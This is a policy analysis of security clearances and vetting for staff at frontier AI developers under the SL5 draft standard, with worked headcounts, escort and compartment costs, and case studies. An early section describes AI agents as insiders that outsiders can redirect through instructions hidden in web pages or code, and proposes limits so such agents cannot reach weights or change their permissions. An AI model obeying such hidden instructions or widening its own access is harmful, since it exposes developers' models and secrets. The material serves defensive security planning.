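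### AI agents with staff permissions

AI agents can hold the same permissions as staff. Delaney and colleagues note that developers' internal models often have access to training infrastructure, model weights and security controls. No government can clear an agent, because it has no debts, relatives or former employers for an investigator to check.

Some ideas from personnel security still apply to AI agents. Martin and Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They compare human and AI insiders on several points, including how much access the insiders have, whether an outsider is directing them and when they first become inclined to do harm. Most known human insiders developed that inclination only after they were hired. An agent's behaviour can also change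 after an update, so a company would need to retest it after each one, just as continuous vetting keeps checking people after the first investigation.

Outsiders can direct an agent more easily than an employee, because they can hide instructions in a web page or a piece of code that the agent will read. The SL5 draft would have the company hold all outside data in a separate area until it had been screened, but Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The company therefore has to limit what an agent can do if the screening fails. For example, an agent that reads outside material should not be able to reach the weights or change its own permissions.

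Outsiders can also have indirect access through an agent they direct. If a contractor has no account on the systems that hold the weights but can instruct an agent that has one, the company should vet him as if the account were his.

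## How many people would be cleared at each security level?

At a hypothetical developer with 5,000 employees that aimed for SL5, a government might have to clear anywhere from 20 to about 1,550 people. Much of the difference depends on whether the government clears people because of what they could do to the model or because of the rooms they work in. Below SL5, the number could be zero, because RAND's benchmarks for those levels rely on company screening. Nearly all the inputs to these totals are assumptions that a reader can replace.

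### How large are the developers?

According to press reports from 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had roughly 2,000 to 7,000 employees. All three are probably larger now, so 5,000 employees is a plausible size for an invented company but doesn't represent any of them. Company accounts can cover much less than the whole business. For example, OpenAI's UK arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

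A developer's total headcount is a poor guide to the number of clearances it would need. It could double its sales force without adding anyone who needs vetting. A government would need to know how many people have each kind of access. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report those numbers confidentially.

Even a company's own list of weight custodians may be too short. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Anyone who uses such a laptop can copy the weights, whether or not they are on the list.

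### Counting each person once

Five groups might need clearances: people with direct access to the weights (W), privileged administrators (A), holders of the most valuable insights (I), leaders who can overrule the security staff (L), and outsiders with similar power (O). Some people belong to more than one group but need only one clearance. The cleared population C is therefore the union of the groups, meaning everyone who belongs to at least one of them:

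C = |W ∪ A ∪ I ∪ L ∪ O|

The vertical bars stand for the number of people in a group. For two groups, the formula is |W ∪ A| = |W| + |A| − |W ∩ A|, where W ∩ A is the set of people in both. If a company has 20 custodians and 120 administrators, and 10 people are both, it has 130 people to clear.

The full formula has 31 terms for five groups. It is easier to take the groups in order and add only the people not already counted, as the table does for the invented company. The table places outsiders by what they can do, so a cloud provider's engineer appears among the administrators.

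| Group | People in the group | Already counted | New people | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight custodians | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Privileged administrators | 120 | 10 | 110 | 130 |
| Leaders who can overrule the security staff | 6 | 1 | 5 | 135 |
| Holders of top insights | 250 | 35 | 215 | 350 |
| Everyone who works on the secured network | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 | 1,550 |

The 20 custodians are RAND's SL3 limit on how many people can copy the weights. The other figures are guesses. The 120 administrators include 40 outsiders, and the leader already counted is a head of security who also has administrator powers. The 250 insight holders include ten outside evaluators. That 250 is between the dozens of people Aschenbrenner thought needed the details of one breakthrough and the roughly 1,000 who, by Dean's estimate, knew a leading developer's secrets fairly broadly.

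The 1,500 people on the secured network include 100 outside technicians who were not in any earlier group. Fifty of the 350 people counted earlier, such as help-desk contractors and some of the leaders, do not work on that network, so adding them brings the final total to 1,550. That total is made up of 1,400 employees, or 28 per cent of the payroll, and 150 outsiders.

Simply adding up the groups would give 1,896 people, which is 22 per cent too many.

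### Four designs for a company of 5,000

A government that cleared only the weight custodians would vet 20 people. This would be cheap, but it would leave out the 115 administrators and leaders. An intelligence service that found the custodians hard to recruit could approach an administrator or leader instead.

Adding those people brings the total to 135. That covers most of the ways one person could cause the loss of the weights, but few of the researchers who could describe a training method to a rival. Adding the people who hold top insights raises the total to 350. If the government cleared everyone who works on the secured network, the total would be 1,550.

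These totals depend most on the assumptions about how many people hold top insights and how many work on the secured network. The next table varies the first number from 100 to 1,000 and the second from 750 to 3,000. The share of insight holders already counted stays at 14 per cent, and the number of cleared people who work off the network stays at 50.

| Who is cleared | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
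| Weight custodians only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Custodians, administrators and leaders | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| The same, plus holders of top insights | 221 | 350 | 995 |
| Everyone on the secured network, plus the 50 who work off it | 800 | 1,550 | 3,050 |

No other assumption changes the larger totals as much. For instance, doubling the number of administrators would add at most 120 people to any of those totals.

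A company with weak internal barriers could have to clear 995 people just because of the insights they know, while a company with a small secured network could clear everyone on it with only 800 clearances. Reducing the number of people who know the secrets may therefore avoid more clearances than choosing a narrower rule for who must be cleared.

That reduction is harder for insights than for weights. RAND points out that many more people need to know a model's architecture, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers who make the model run efficiently.

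Citizenship could also make it impossible to carry out the widest design in full. Thiergart said an extremely high proportion of technical staff at frontier developers are not US citizens, though this was an informal impression from dealing with the companies. If 30 per cent of the 1,550 people were foreign nationals who could not get a US clearance, the government could clear only 1,085. The company would have to move the other 465 off the secured network or find another way to supervise them.

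### The Red Zone rule

A literal reading of the SL5 draft produces something very like the widest design. The draft divides a developer's premises into Red Zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network connection to that information. A Red Zone is a sealed space with no wireless devices and, unless a safety code requires them, no windows.

Every system that can reach protected information over the network has to be in a Red Zone. That includes a researcher's terminal in a San Francisco office, hundreds of miles from the data centre. Such offices are hard to avoid because, as Thiergart noted, few frontier engineers want to move to the desert to be near the machines. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* defines protected information as "covered models and secrets", so a room where people work only on secret training methods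 would also have to be a Red Zone.

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires anyone in these rooms without an escort to be at SenL-5, even if their work never involves the weights. It explicitly requires an escort for people at SenL-4, so SenL-2, SenL-3 and SenL-4 would have little practical use on the secured network.

If the government, not the company, vetted everyone at SenL-5, the rule would cover all 1,500 people on the invented company's secured network.

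The rule appears to come from US government standards for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence, which the draft adapts by replacing the government clearance with SenL-5. Clearing people by location is normal in government. Sandia National Laboratories (2023), which works on US nuclear weapons, requires a clearance for unescorted access to its "Limited" and more restricted areas. New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, the GCSB, has a similar rule for areas that hold Top Secret information.

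Government rules usually match the clearance to the information in the room. The US Department of Energy, which oversees Sandia, has a lower clearance called L and a higher one called Q. The SL5 draft has five tiers but would require the highest for every Red Zone, whether the room contained the weights or a terminal for editing research code.

Someone left alone in a terminal room could photograph a screen or attach a device supplied by an intelligence service, which is a reason to be strict even there. But a second person in the room would deter much of this, and that person would not need to be a weight custodian. The NIST rule on which the draft builds also lets an organisation define its own authorisation for each facility, so a company could follow the rule while requiring SenL-3 for terminal rooms and SenL-5 for the weight enclaves.

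### Could escorts replace clearances?

The draft does not limit how many people one escort may watch. The Department of Energy's *Escort Procedures for Visitors* (2024) allows at most three visitors per cleared escort in security areas at the department's headquarters.

If the invented company applied that ratio and cleared only the 350 people in the third design, the other 1,200 people on the secured network would need 400 escorts during working hours. Only 300 of the cleared people work on the network, so the company would be 100 escorts short even if all 300 escorted full-time.

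The developer could hire 400 full-time escorts and have them cleared, which would bring the cleared population to 750, about half the number in the widest design. More than half of those cleared would then be escorts. Programmers are also harder to supervise than the same number of visitors on a tour, because an escort might not understand what is on their screens.

Waiting for escorts could cost a developer more than the escorts' wages. Staff costs at OpenAI's UK arm averaged about £2.3 million a person in 2025, as Ingham reported. If 1,200 people at that cost each lost one hour of each 40-hour week waiting for an escort, the company would lose about £70 million of work a year. The £2.3 million average is probably too high for most developers because it includes share awards and comes from one small office. Even at a tenth of that cost per person, the company would lose £7 million a year,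 enough to vet many people.

### Did the June revision change the rule?

The SL5 Task Force softened the rule in its revised screening text, which ties vetting to unescorted access to the weight enclaves and does not mention Red Zones. But its *Security Architecture Overview* still requires SenL-5 for unescorted access to any Red Zone. The standard is still at version 0.1 but has an update dated 4 June, according to *About*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026).

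The overview may be older than the new screening text. The two do not strictly contradict each other, though, because one covers vetting for the enclaves and the other covers entry to all secured rooms. A careful company that followed both would still have to put all 1,500 people at SenL-5.

If the enclave rule replaced the Red Zone rule, the number of people cleared would depend on where an enclave's boundary lies. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* leaves undecided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building to isolate it.

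If the company kept the model weights in a separate building, it could count the people with a reason to go inside, who might number 100. In a shared hall, even if the weights had their own rack, a technician repairing the next rack would be within arm's reach of them. Someone would have to decide whether a locked cabinet denies technicians access. If it does not, every technician who works in the hall would need vetting.

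### Keeping two people in every room

The draft's rule that two authorised people must always be present creates a need for staff that has nothing to do with research. Suppose the company has four secured sites and keeps two people at each one around the clock. There are 168 hours in a week, so the calculation is:

- 4 sites × 2 people × 168 hours = 1,344 hours a week
- 1,344 ÷ 40 hours a person = 33.6 people
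- 33.6 × 1.2, to allow for leave = 40.3 people

The invented company would need about 40 people to cover its four sites, or roughly ten for each. Its 20 custodians could cover only two of the sites, and would have no time for other work.

The total would be smaller if two of the sites were offices that closed at night. The draft's facility requirements include an alarm-response time for unoccupied rooms, which suggests a Red Zone may sometimes be empty. If the two offices were open 60 hours a week, the weekly total would fall to 912 hours and the company would need about 28 people.

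Repairs could push the number up again. If each of the four sites had ten two-hour repair visits a day, and the people already on duty were too busy to act as escorts, the visits would take 560 escort-hours a week. Covering those hours would require about 17 more people, with the same allowance for leave.

These staff would need SenL-5 clearance to be in the room, but not an account on any system there. The company should treat them as guards and give them no power to copy or approve anything. If none of the 40 were already on the list, they would raise the total for custodians, administrators and leaders from 135 to 175. They would add few people to the widest design, because most night staff at a data centre already count as working on the secured network.

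### The work of vetting and rescreening

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company that had cleared nobody in advance would need all its first investigations finished in that time. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the industry, and the number of cases would slow it further.

After that, the company's own vetting path requires rescreening at SenL-5 every 13 months, so on average 12/13 of the group is rescreened each year. The last column of the table assumes that each rescreening takes an investigator 30 hours, including interviews, and that an investigator has 1,500 hours a year for this work.

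| Who is cleared | People | First investigations a week | Rescreenings a year | Investigators for rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight custodians only | 20 | About 1 | 18 | Less than 1 |
| Custodians, administrators and leaders | 135 | 5 | 125 | 3 |
| The same, plus holders of top insights | 350 | 13 | 323 | 7 |
| Everyone on the secured network, plus the 50 who work off it | 1,550 | 60 | 1,431 | 29 |

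The company would also have to rescreen its other employees, because the draft gives every position a sensitivity level. If they were all at SenL-1, which requires rescreening every 18 months, the company would carry out about 3,340 rescreenings a year with only the 20 custodians at SenL-5, and about 3,830 in the widest design. That is only 15 per cent more cases, but far more of them would involve interviews with the employee and their referees.

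Under government vetting, 1,550 people would each submit a new questionnaire every five years, or about 310 questionnaires a year. Investigators would also have to follow up warnings from the automated checks. If 5 per cent of the group triggered one each year, they would have another 78 cases to review annually.

### Why can stricter security mean more clearances?

As a company moves to higher security levels, fewer people can reach the weights directly, but more people may need clearances. The table shows this for the invented company, assuming a development team of 600 and a constant 20 custodians from SL3 upwards.

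| Level | People with direct access to the weights | Government vetting | People cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 600, the whole development team | Not in the benchmark | 0 |
| SL3 | 20 who can copy the weights; up to 150 who can run code beside them | Not in the benchmark | 0 |
| SL4 | 20 | Not in the benchmark | 0 |
| SL5 for weights only | 20 | Left open | 20 to 175 |
| SL5 for weights and insights | 20 | Clearances, or an equivalent, for specific insights | 350 to 390 |
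| SL5 with the Red Zone rule read literally | 20 | SenL-5, through the company or the government | About 1,550 |

The higher figures in the two rows above the last include the 40 people who keep watch in the secured rooms.

The counts at the lower levels are zero because the company is not trying to stop a state from recruiting its staff, not because the staff are more trustworthy. At SL2, 600 people could copy the model. Government vetting becomes worth considering only when the company aims to stop a state, and by then it has already taken direct access away from most of those 600 people.

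But the company then depends on the people who run the new controls, including those who work in the secured rooms overnight. At SL2, many of these people had no access to the weights, and some of their jobs did not exist. The company might accept ordinary screening for them if it only had to stop a criminal gang, but it has a reason to ask for more when the threat is a state that can spend years recruiting one person.

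The number of people who need clearance grows most when the company widens what it protects. Thiergart and colleagues say a site's construction rules should depend on whether the company is guarding only against theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage and theft of insights. The clearance rules could depend on the same choice. A company that wanted SL5 for its weights and a lower level for its insights could keep ordinary research terminals outside the strictest rule, and the number of people cleared could stay below 200.

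A company that wanted SL5 for both could reduce the total by moving work that involves no secrets into Black Zones, which can be in the same building. If 500 of the 1,500 people could do their jobs there, the widest design would cover about 1,050 people instead of 1,550. The reduction would depend on how well the company could separate its work, because a researcher who needed a secured terminal for even one hour a day would still need clearance. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartments common in US government programmes would lower AI developers' productivity too much.

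## Can one company run a cleared and an uncleared workforce?

Thousands of American companies employ people both with and without security clearances. This usually works because the secret work is a small part of the business, or because a separate team adds it at the end. A frontier AI developer would find it harder, because most of its technical staff work every day on the models and training methods it wants to protect. It would have to divide its researchers by clearance or leave most of its secrets with uncleared staff.

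### What would separate the two groups?

Office space is the easiest thing to divide. Cleared staff could have their own building, or a floor with its own entrance, and uncleared colleagues would need an escort to visit. The cleared network would have no connection to the ordinary one, so a cleared researcher would use two computers and could not copy text between them.

Code is harder to separate, because a training run uses shared software that hundreds of people may maintain. Organisations that handle classified information usually let the cleared side copy anything the uncleared side writes, but nothing goes back without a review. If a cleared engineer finds a bug in the shared software, she must get permission to tell the people who maintain it, or fix her own copy and repeat the fix whenever she imports a new version.

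The company would also have to divide its AI tools. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that run on an outside vendor's systems. In-house assistants can also leak information, so each workforce would need its own.

Meetings and management would also change. A weekly meeting where every team reports its progress would become two. An uncleared manager could not read her cleared staff's work, so she could not judge who deserved promotion. The company would have to get her cleared or give her staff a second manager for technical matters.

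### Dr. Chen's question

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how such divisions work with Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data at a fictional AI company. Another team there has a recipe for training models with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data so that her team can decide which data to prioritise, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

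In a company without compartments, an employee asks a colleague for the recipe on Slack. He pastes the whole recipe into a channel that dozens of people can see, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company's systems are more secure, but any employee with a login can still read the recipe.

At ISL2, only the recipe team and people with a specific need can open the team's files. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who passes the question to the team's leader. The leader judges what to share and sends a summary that answers her question.

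At ISL3, the two teams become formal compartments with the codewords ALPINE and SUMMIT. The head of ALPINE authorises the request, and an ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The summary goes to SUMMIT through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent SUMMIT anything before. An insider who tried to collect summaries from many compartments would leave a visible trail.

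ISL4 requires two ALPINE staff to approve the request. Dr. Chen's copy of the summary carries a hidden marker that identifies it, and her computer restricts where she can send any document based on the summary. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files.

At ISL5, the teams work in separate buildings with no network between them, and Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are not cleared to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and the company moves it on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

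RAND lists these steps but does not estimate how long they take, so the delays in the table are guesses.

| Level | Who has to act | Delay for one answer | Delay for four answers in a row | What a thief could get through Dr. Chen's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | One colleague | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | The recipe |
| ISL2 | Her manager and the other team's leader | 1 day | 4 days | The summary and her own team's work |
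| ISL3 | The compartment's owner and a researcher | 3 days | 12 days | The same, but unusual requests raise an alert |
| ISL4 | Two approvers, a researcher and transfer staff | 1 week | 4 weeks | The same, but her copy is traceable |
| ISL5 | Administrators, two researchers, a security officer and two people for the transfer | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | The same, but only from inside an isolated site |

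ISL2 gives the biggest improvement for the least delay, because Dr. Chen's account no longer gives access to the recipe. The higher levels are for attackers who can take over whole servers or recruit staff. They cause long delays when one answer leads to another question, as often happens in research. If the recipe will be valuable for six months, an eight-week wait uses up almost a third of that time.

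At ISL5 the summary's writers cannot talk to Dr. Chen, so they may leave out the detail she needs. The summary could also give a rival a useful clue, such as what kind of data the recipe works best with. The hidden marker helps trace a copied file, but not a spy who retells its contents in her own words.

A company could use the same procedure between its two workforces. Only cleared staff would have access to ALPINE, and Dr. Chen would be on the uncleared side.

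### Why can't a researcher join two top compartments?

RAND's ISL5 benchmark also separates cleared people from one another. Staff in the most sensitive compartments may work in only one compartment or a closely related group of them, and a transfer requires a formal review and sometimes a cooling-off period. A foreign intelligence service that recruits one of them gets one compartment's secrets and has to start again to get another's.

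Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the rule is particularly hard on AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several fields. Suppose one team invents a model design that saves memory, and another saves memory by training with less precise numbers. Each method works alone, but training fails when the company uses both. Someone who understood both might find the cause in an afternoon, but the rule allows nobody to know both. Six top compartments make 15 pairs, and no researcher may study any pair directly.

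Merging the six compartments into three would leave only three such pairs, but each member, including any spy, would know about twice as much. Software can do some of the combining. At ISL3, RAND lists a measure that combines insight data only when a job runs, so nobody has to hold all the pieces beforehand. If the job fails, though, an engineer may have to look at all of them to find out why.

Los Alamos faced the same choice during the Second World War. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, wanted strict compartments. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded him that the physicists had to discuss one another's problems, and held a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff. The laboratory tested a bomb 27 months after opening. Its staff also included the spies Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Stricter compartments might have limited what they could give away,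 but might also have delayed the bomb.

### Laboratories and companies that already split their staff

The US Department of Energy separates some of its classified and unclassified work by laboratory. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory does no classified research, while Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design nuclear weapons. Livermore also divides its own site. In 2011 it and Sandia opened a shared campus where visiting researchers can work without a clearance, outside the two labs' high-security areas. Livermore runs classified weapons simulations on its El Capitan supercomputer and unclassified science on Tuolumne, which has the same design but is about a tenth the size.

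Researchers can develop a method on Tuolumne and then use it on El Capitan. This works well because much of the physics and software is public, while the weapons data are secret. An AI developer would often want to protect the method itself, so its uncleared researchers could not develop it in the open first.

Defence contractors often add the secret parts last. Boeing's P-8, a submarine-hunting aircraft, is based on the 737 airliner. The company assembles it on a separate line at its 737 factory near Seattle, then flies it to another site to install the military systems. Most people who design and build airliners therefore need no clearance. An AI developer that trained a general model and then adapted it for an intelligence agency could divide its staff in the same way, but clearances would then protect only the adaptation, not the general model.

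A company can split its management lines, as the British company BAE Systems has done. Its American subsidiary does classified work under an agreement that limits the parent's access. Mike Turner, then the group's chief executive, said in 2006 that he and his British colleagues could see the subsidiary's financial results but could not see many of its technologies and programmes. A parent can manage a subsidiary this way when the subsidiary has its own products and customers. This would be harder for the leaders of an AI developer because they have to decide which research to combine in the next model.

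Technology companies have cleared divisions that run products mostly built by uncleared colleagues. Amazon opened a cloud region for Top Secret data in 2014, and Google set up a subsidiary for government customers in 2022. The cleared side may get new products late. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Microsoft made it available to US intelligence agencies on an isolated network in May 2024, after 18 months of work, and OpenAI released its successor, GPT-4o, the same month.

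AI developers now have similar teams. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. The prototypes the companies built became the basis for AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised cleared engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers also involved. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, so its cleared staff can keep working on them after delivery.

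Anthropic's job adverts show how such a team stays in touch with the rest of the company. Its *Solutions Architect, National Security* role, first posted in February 2026, requires an active Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information. The architect works with customers and with Anthropic's product and research teams. This helps the researchers learn what government users need, but the architect must describe problems without revealing classified details.

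Anthropic's cleared staff may also have helped develop models, not just install finished ones. AIChief reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the company's public-sector business, said in a sworn declaration that staff had gone through government clearance vetting and that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared people to develop models for classified systems. He was defending his employer in a lawsuit against the government's argument that its foreign employees were a security risk. His statement does not show that everyone who worked on the underlying model had a clearance.

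Classified work can also disappear quickly. Anthropic's legal complaint described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. By September 2026, about 90 per cent of Claude's classified work there had moved to other suppliers, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). A developer whose clearances depend on one customer could lose its reason for sponsorship while its models still needed protection.

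### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft tried having uncleared experts work under cleared supervision. In July 2025 the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that engineers in China had helped to maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data. Pentagon rules allowed only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents to access it, but Microsoft relied on a global workforce.

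The company's solution was the "digital escort", an American with a security clearance who entered commands for a foreign engineer. The engineer opened a repair request, met the escort on a video call, and sent commands, which the escort copied into the government system. One contractor had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges with engineers in China each month.

Many escorts could not tell whether the commands were safe. The contractor advertised a job starting at $18 an hour that listed a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as only preferred. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script named "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. One escort thought someone would eventually notice a harmful change, but did not know whether they would notice before it did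 damage.

Microsoft said that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that requests went through another internal review. Erickson said the arrangement at least provided a recording and a witness. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop it, said that activity logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica did not identify any attack carried out through an escort, so the case is evidence of weak supervision but not of theft.

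Government guidelines for on-site maintenance had already called for escorts who were both fully cleared and technically qualified. The Pentagon had also raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to do the work themselves. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with officials, said hiring them would have made the move to the cloud too expensive.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July 2025. The Pentagon then banned its technology suppliers from using staff based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). But shortly before the ban, the Pentagon told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country.

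An AI developer would face a larger skills gap if it asked a security guard to watch an expert change a training program. A cleared engineer who could understand the change would be a better supervisor, but would probably be one of the scarce people the company wanted for research. Reviewing the code before running it would help, because the reviewer would have a day to examine a change instead of a few seconds during a call. The company could reserve live supervision for urgent repairs and limit what each repair could alter.

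### Three places to draw the line

A developer could draw the line around its model weights, around its newest models, or around a unit that works only for the government.

| Line | Inside | Outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Weight custodians, privileged administrators and a few leaders | Most researchers, who use restricted interfaces | Researchers can still reveal training methods |
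| Newest models | Everyone who builds or tests unreleased models | Staff who work on older models or released products | It includes much of the research department |
| Government-only unit | Staff who adapt and support models for classified use | The main research workforce | The company's own secrets stay outside |

Requiring clearance only for people with direct access to the weights would disrupt research least. At the hypothetical company with 5,000 employees, 135 people would need clearance, and most researchers could still share code and discuss ideas. This works only if those researchers use the weights through restricted interfaces.

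Requiring clearance for work on the newest models would protect more secrets, but the work that required clearance would change with every release. If a company released a model every four months and each clearance took eight months, a researcher who applied to join the team for one model might receive her clearance two releases later.

Anthropic experienced something close to this in June 2026, when it cut its foreign staff off from two models for 18 days because of the Commerce Department's order. The episode shows that a government can suddenly end employees' access to their company's best models. A planned scheme would need to give people time to hand over their work.

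The government-only unit is the easiest to set up because an agency already has a reason to sponsor the unit's staff. It protects the agency's information and the adapted versions of a model, but an uncleared workforce still trains the original model and knows how it works. A thief could ignore the classified network and steal the weights or methods from the main company. Linwei Ding, who took chip designs from Google, would have been outside such a unit.

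A split workforce could also hide problems from the people best able to fix them. If a model fails during a classified operation, the cleared unit may be unable to show the model's uncleared designers what happened. OpenAI's plan to include cleared safety researchers would help, as long as they know the model well enough to diagnose the failure without their uncleared colleagues. Otherwise the unit will need to bring those colleagues in under some form of escort.

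The NSA has been considering a narrower clearance requirement, limited to one subject. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, says the agency's proposals include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research. AI models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

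Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. A rule for one subject would affect fewer people than a rule for all new models, but a general-purpose model can do cryptography for anyone. The NSA is therefore also considering limits on what commercial users can do with the models. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research.

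### What would the split cost?

The cleared side would probably work more slowly. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose secure rooms for outside auditors and locked-down laptops for frontier research. They ask, but don't answer, whether a secure room would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent or by a factor of two or ten. If research lost 20 per cent of its output, it would fall almost two and a half months behind each year. For a company with a lead of only three to six months, that delay could do more harm than some thefts.

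Poor tools may slow people down more than physical barriers do. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents on the Pentagon's platform or use it inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate, and the platform handles unclassified work, so the gap does not measure the effect of clearances, but it suggests that a separate cleared network needs tools as good as those outside.

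Waiting for a decision would also take people away from their work. If the company hired 50 people a year for the cleared side and each waited eight months, roughly how long many Top Secret cases took in late 2024, about 33 would be waiting at any moment. They could work on older models or public research, but some would take other jobs. The company could reduce the loss by starting an investigation before it needed the person, if an agency agreed to sponsor it.

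The cryptography case shows how work can be delayed while the rules are unsettled. One of Reuters' sources said the pause the NSA requested had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The pause affected one area of research, so it did not use up two-thirds of the company's overall lead. But when a government stops work before deciding who may continue, it delays everyone, including people who could easily pass the vetting.

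Cleared and uncleared staff might come to feel like two classes. Cleared researchers would get the most interesting projects, while uncleared colleagues might lose access to work they had started. According to Geo News, the government could classify some non-American cryptographers' own research and bar them from seeing it. Equal pay and a separate route to promotion would help, but they would not restore access to lost projects, and resentment could become a security risk.

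RAND's ISL5 requires clearance by a single country, which would exclude some researchers altogether. If 30 per cent of researchers were ineligible and teams had been formed at random, about 97 per cent of ten-person teams would have at least one ineligible member and would need to replace someone or move part of their work. Just Security favours vetting based on risk so that American developers can keep recruiting abroad. That would keep more teams intact, but foreign staff vetted this way would still not meet a rule that required US clearances.

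US employment law also limits how a company can divide its staff. The Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Separate rules prohibit discrimination by national origin. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum, after the company had said that export controls prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025, but the statute remains in force. A developer that voluntarily reserved research jobs for US citizens could therefore break the law, even if a government contract requiring clearances would allow the same restriction.

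## What would government vetting add to company screening, and what could it harm?

A company can do much of the vetting of its cleared staff itself, but a government can also search records that private investigators cannot open and prosecute people who lie to it. These powers matter most for the few jobs in which one hidden tie to a foreign state could lead to the theft of a model or a whole training method. But they also give officials influence over who holds those jobs, which a government that has quarrelled with a developer could misuse.

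### What can only a government check?

Commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 specialists. A clearance investigation also looks at finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. A company could ask about many of these, but it has fewer ways to check the answers.

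| Question | What a company can do | What normally takes a government |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person who they claim to be? | Meet them, inspect documents, call former employers | Compare fingerprints and visa files with its own records |
| Have they committed a crime? | Search public court records | Search the FBI's fingerprint-based records |
| Do they have ties to a foreign intelligence service? | Ask them, and read public sources | Search intelligence files and ask allied services |
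| Have they hidden travel or money? | Ask them, and get a credit report with their consent | Search border records and banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
| Are they lying? | Interview them, and dismiss them if they lied | Prosecute them, or use a polygraph |

Intelligence files are the hardest of these to replace. Suppose an engineer reports that her cousin works at a university abroad. A private investigator can find the cousin's web page, while an intelligence agency may know from an informant that the cousin recruits spies. But the files hold only what the agency and its allies have discovered, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove she has no ties to foreign intelligence.

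Lying on the federal questionnaire can bring up to five years in prison, while lying on a company's form usually means losing the job. The threat of prison probably does little to deter a trained agent, who already risks a longer sentence for spying. It is more likely to make an ordinary employee admit to a debt or a foreign business interest, both of which spy recruiters look for. Federal law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs, but this may be a small loss, since Aldrich Ames passed two while spying.

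The company has the advantage in other areas. It sees its staff every day, knows which files they open, and can stop some impostors without government help. According to Constantin, Anthropic told investors that people seek jobs there under false identities and that it expects this to continue. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean workers who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated photos, while accomplices ran rooms full of company laptops for them. Meeting every new employee and handing over the laptop in person makes this much harder.

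Some companies also hire people who know how the government works. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. An adviser like him can help the company design an interview or judge a threat, but he can't look up an applicant in the CIA's files.

### The SL5 Task Force's two paths

The SL5 Task Force is developing two paths for vetting. It describes the first as a formal partnership in which existing government investigators and adjudicators handle the cases. On the second, companies vet people without the government, using the five sensitivity levels and the "Private SF-86".

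The private form repeats the government's questions, but companies lack the government's powers to check the answers. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need the government's involvement to defend against the attackers SL5 is meant to stop. Their list of open questions begins with whether private vetting is enough.

Private screening also has practical problems. The task force has not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, or how much monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois privacy laws.

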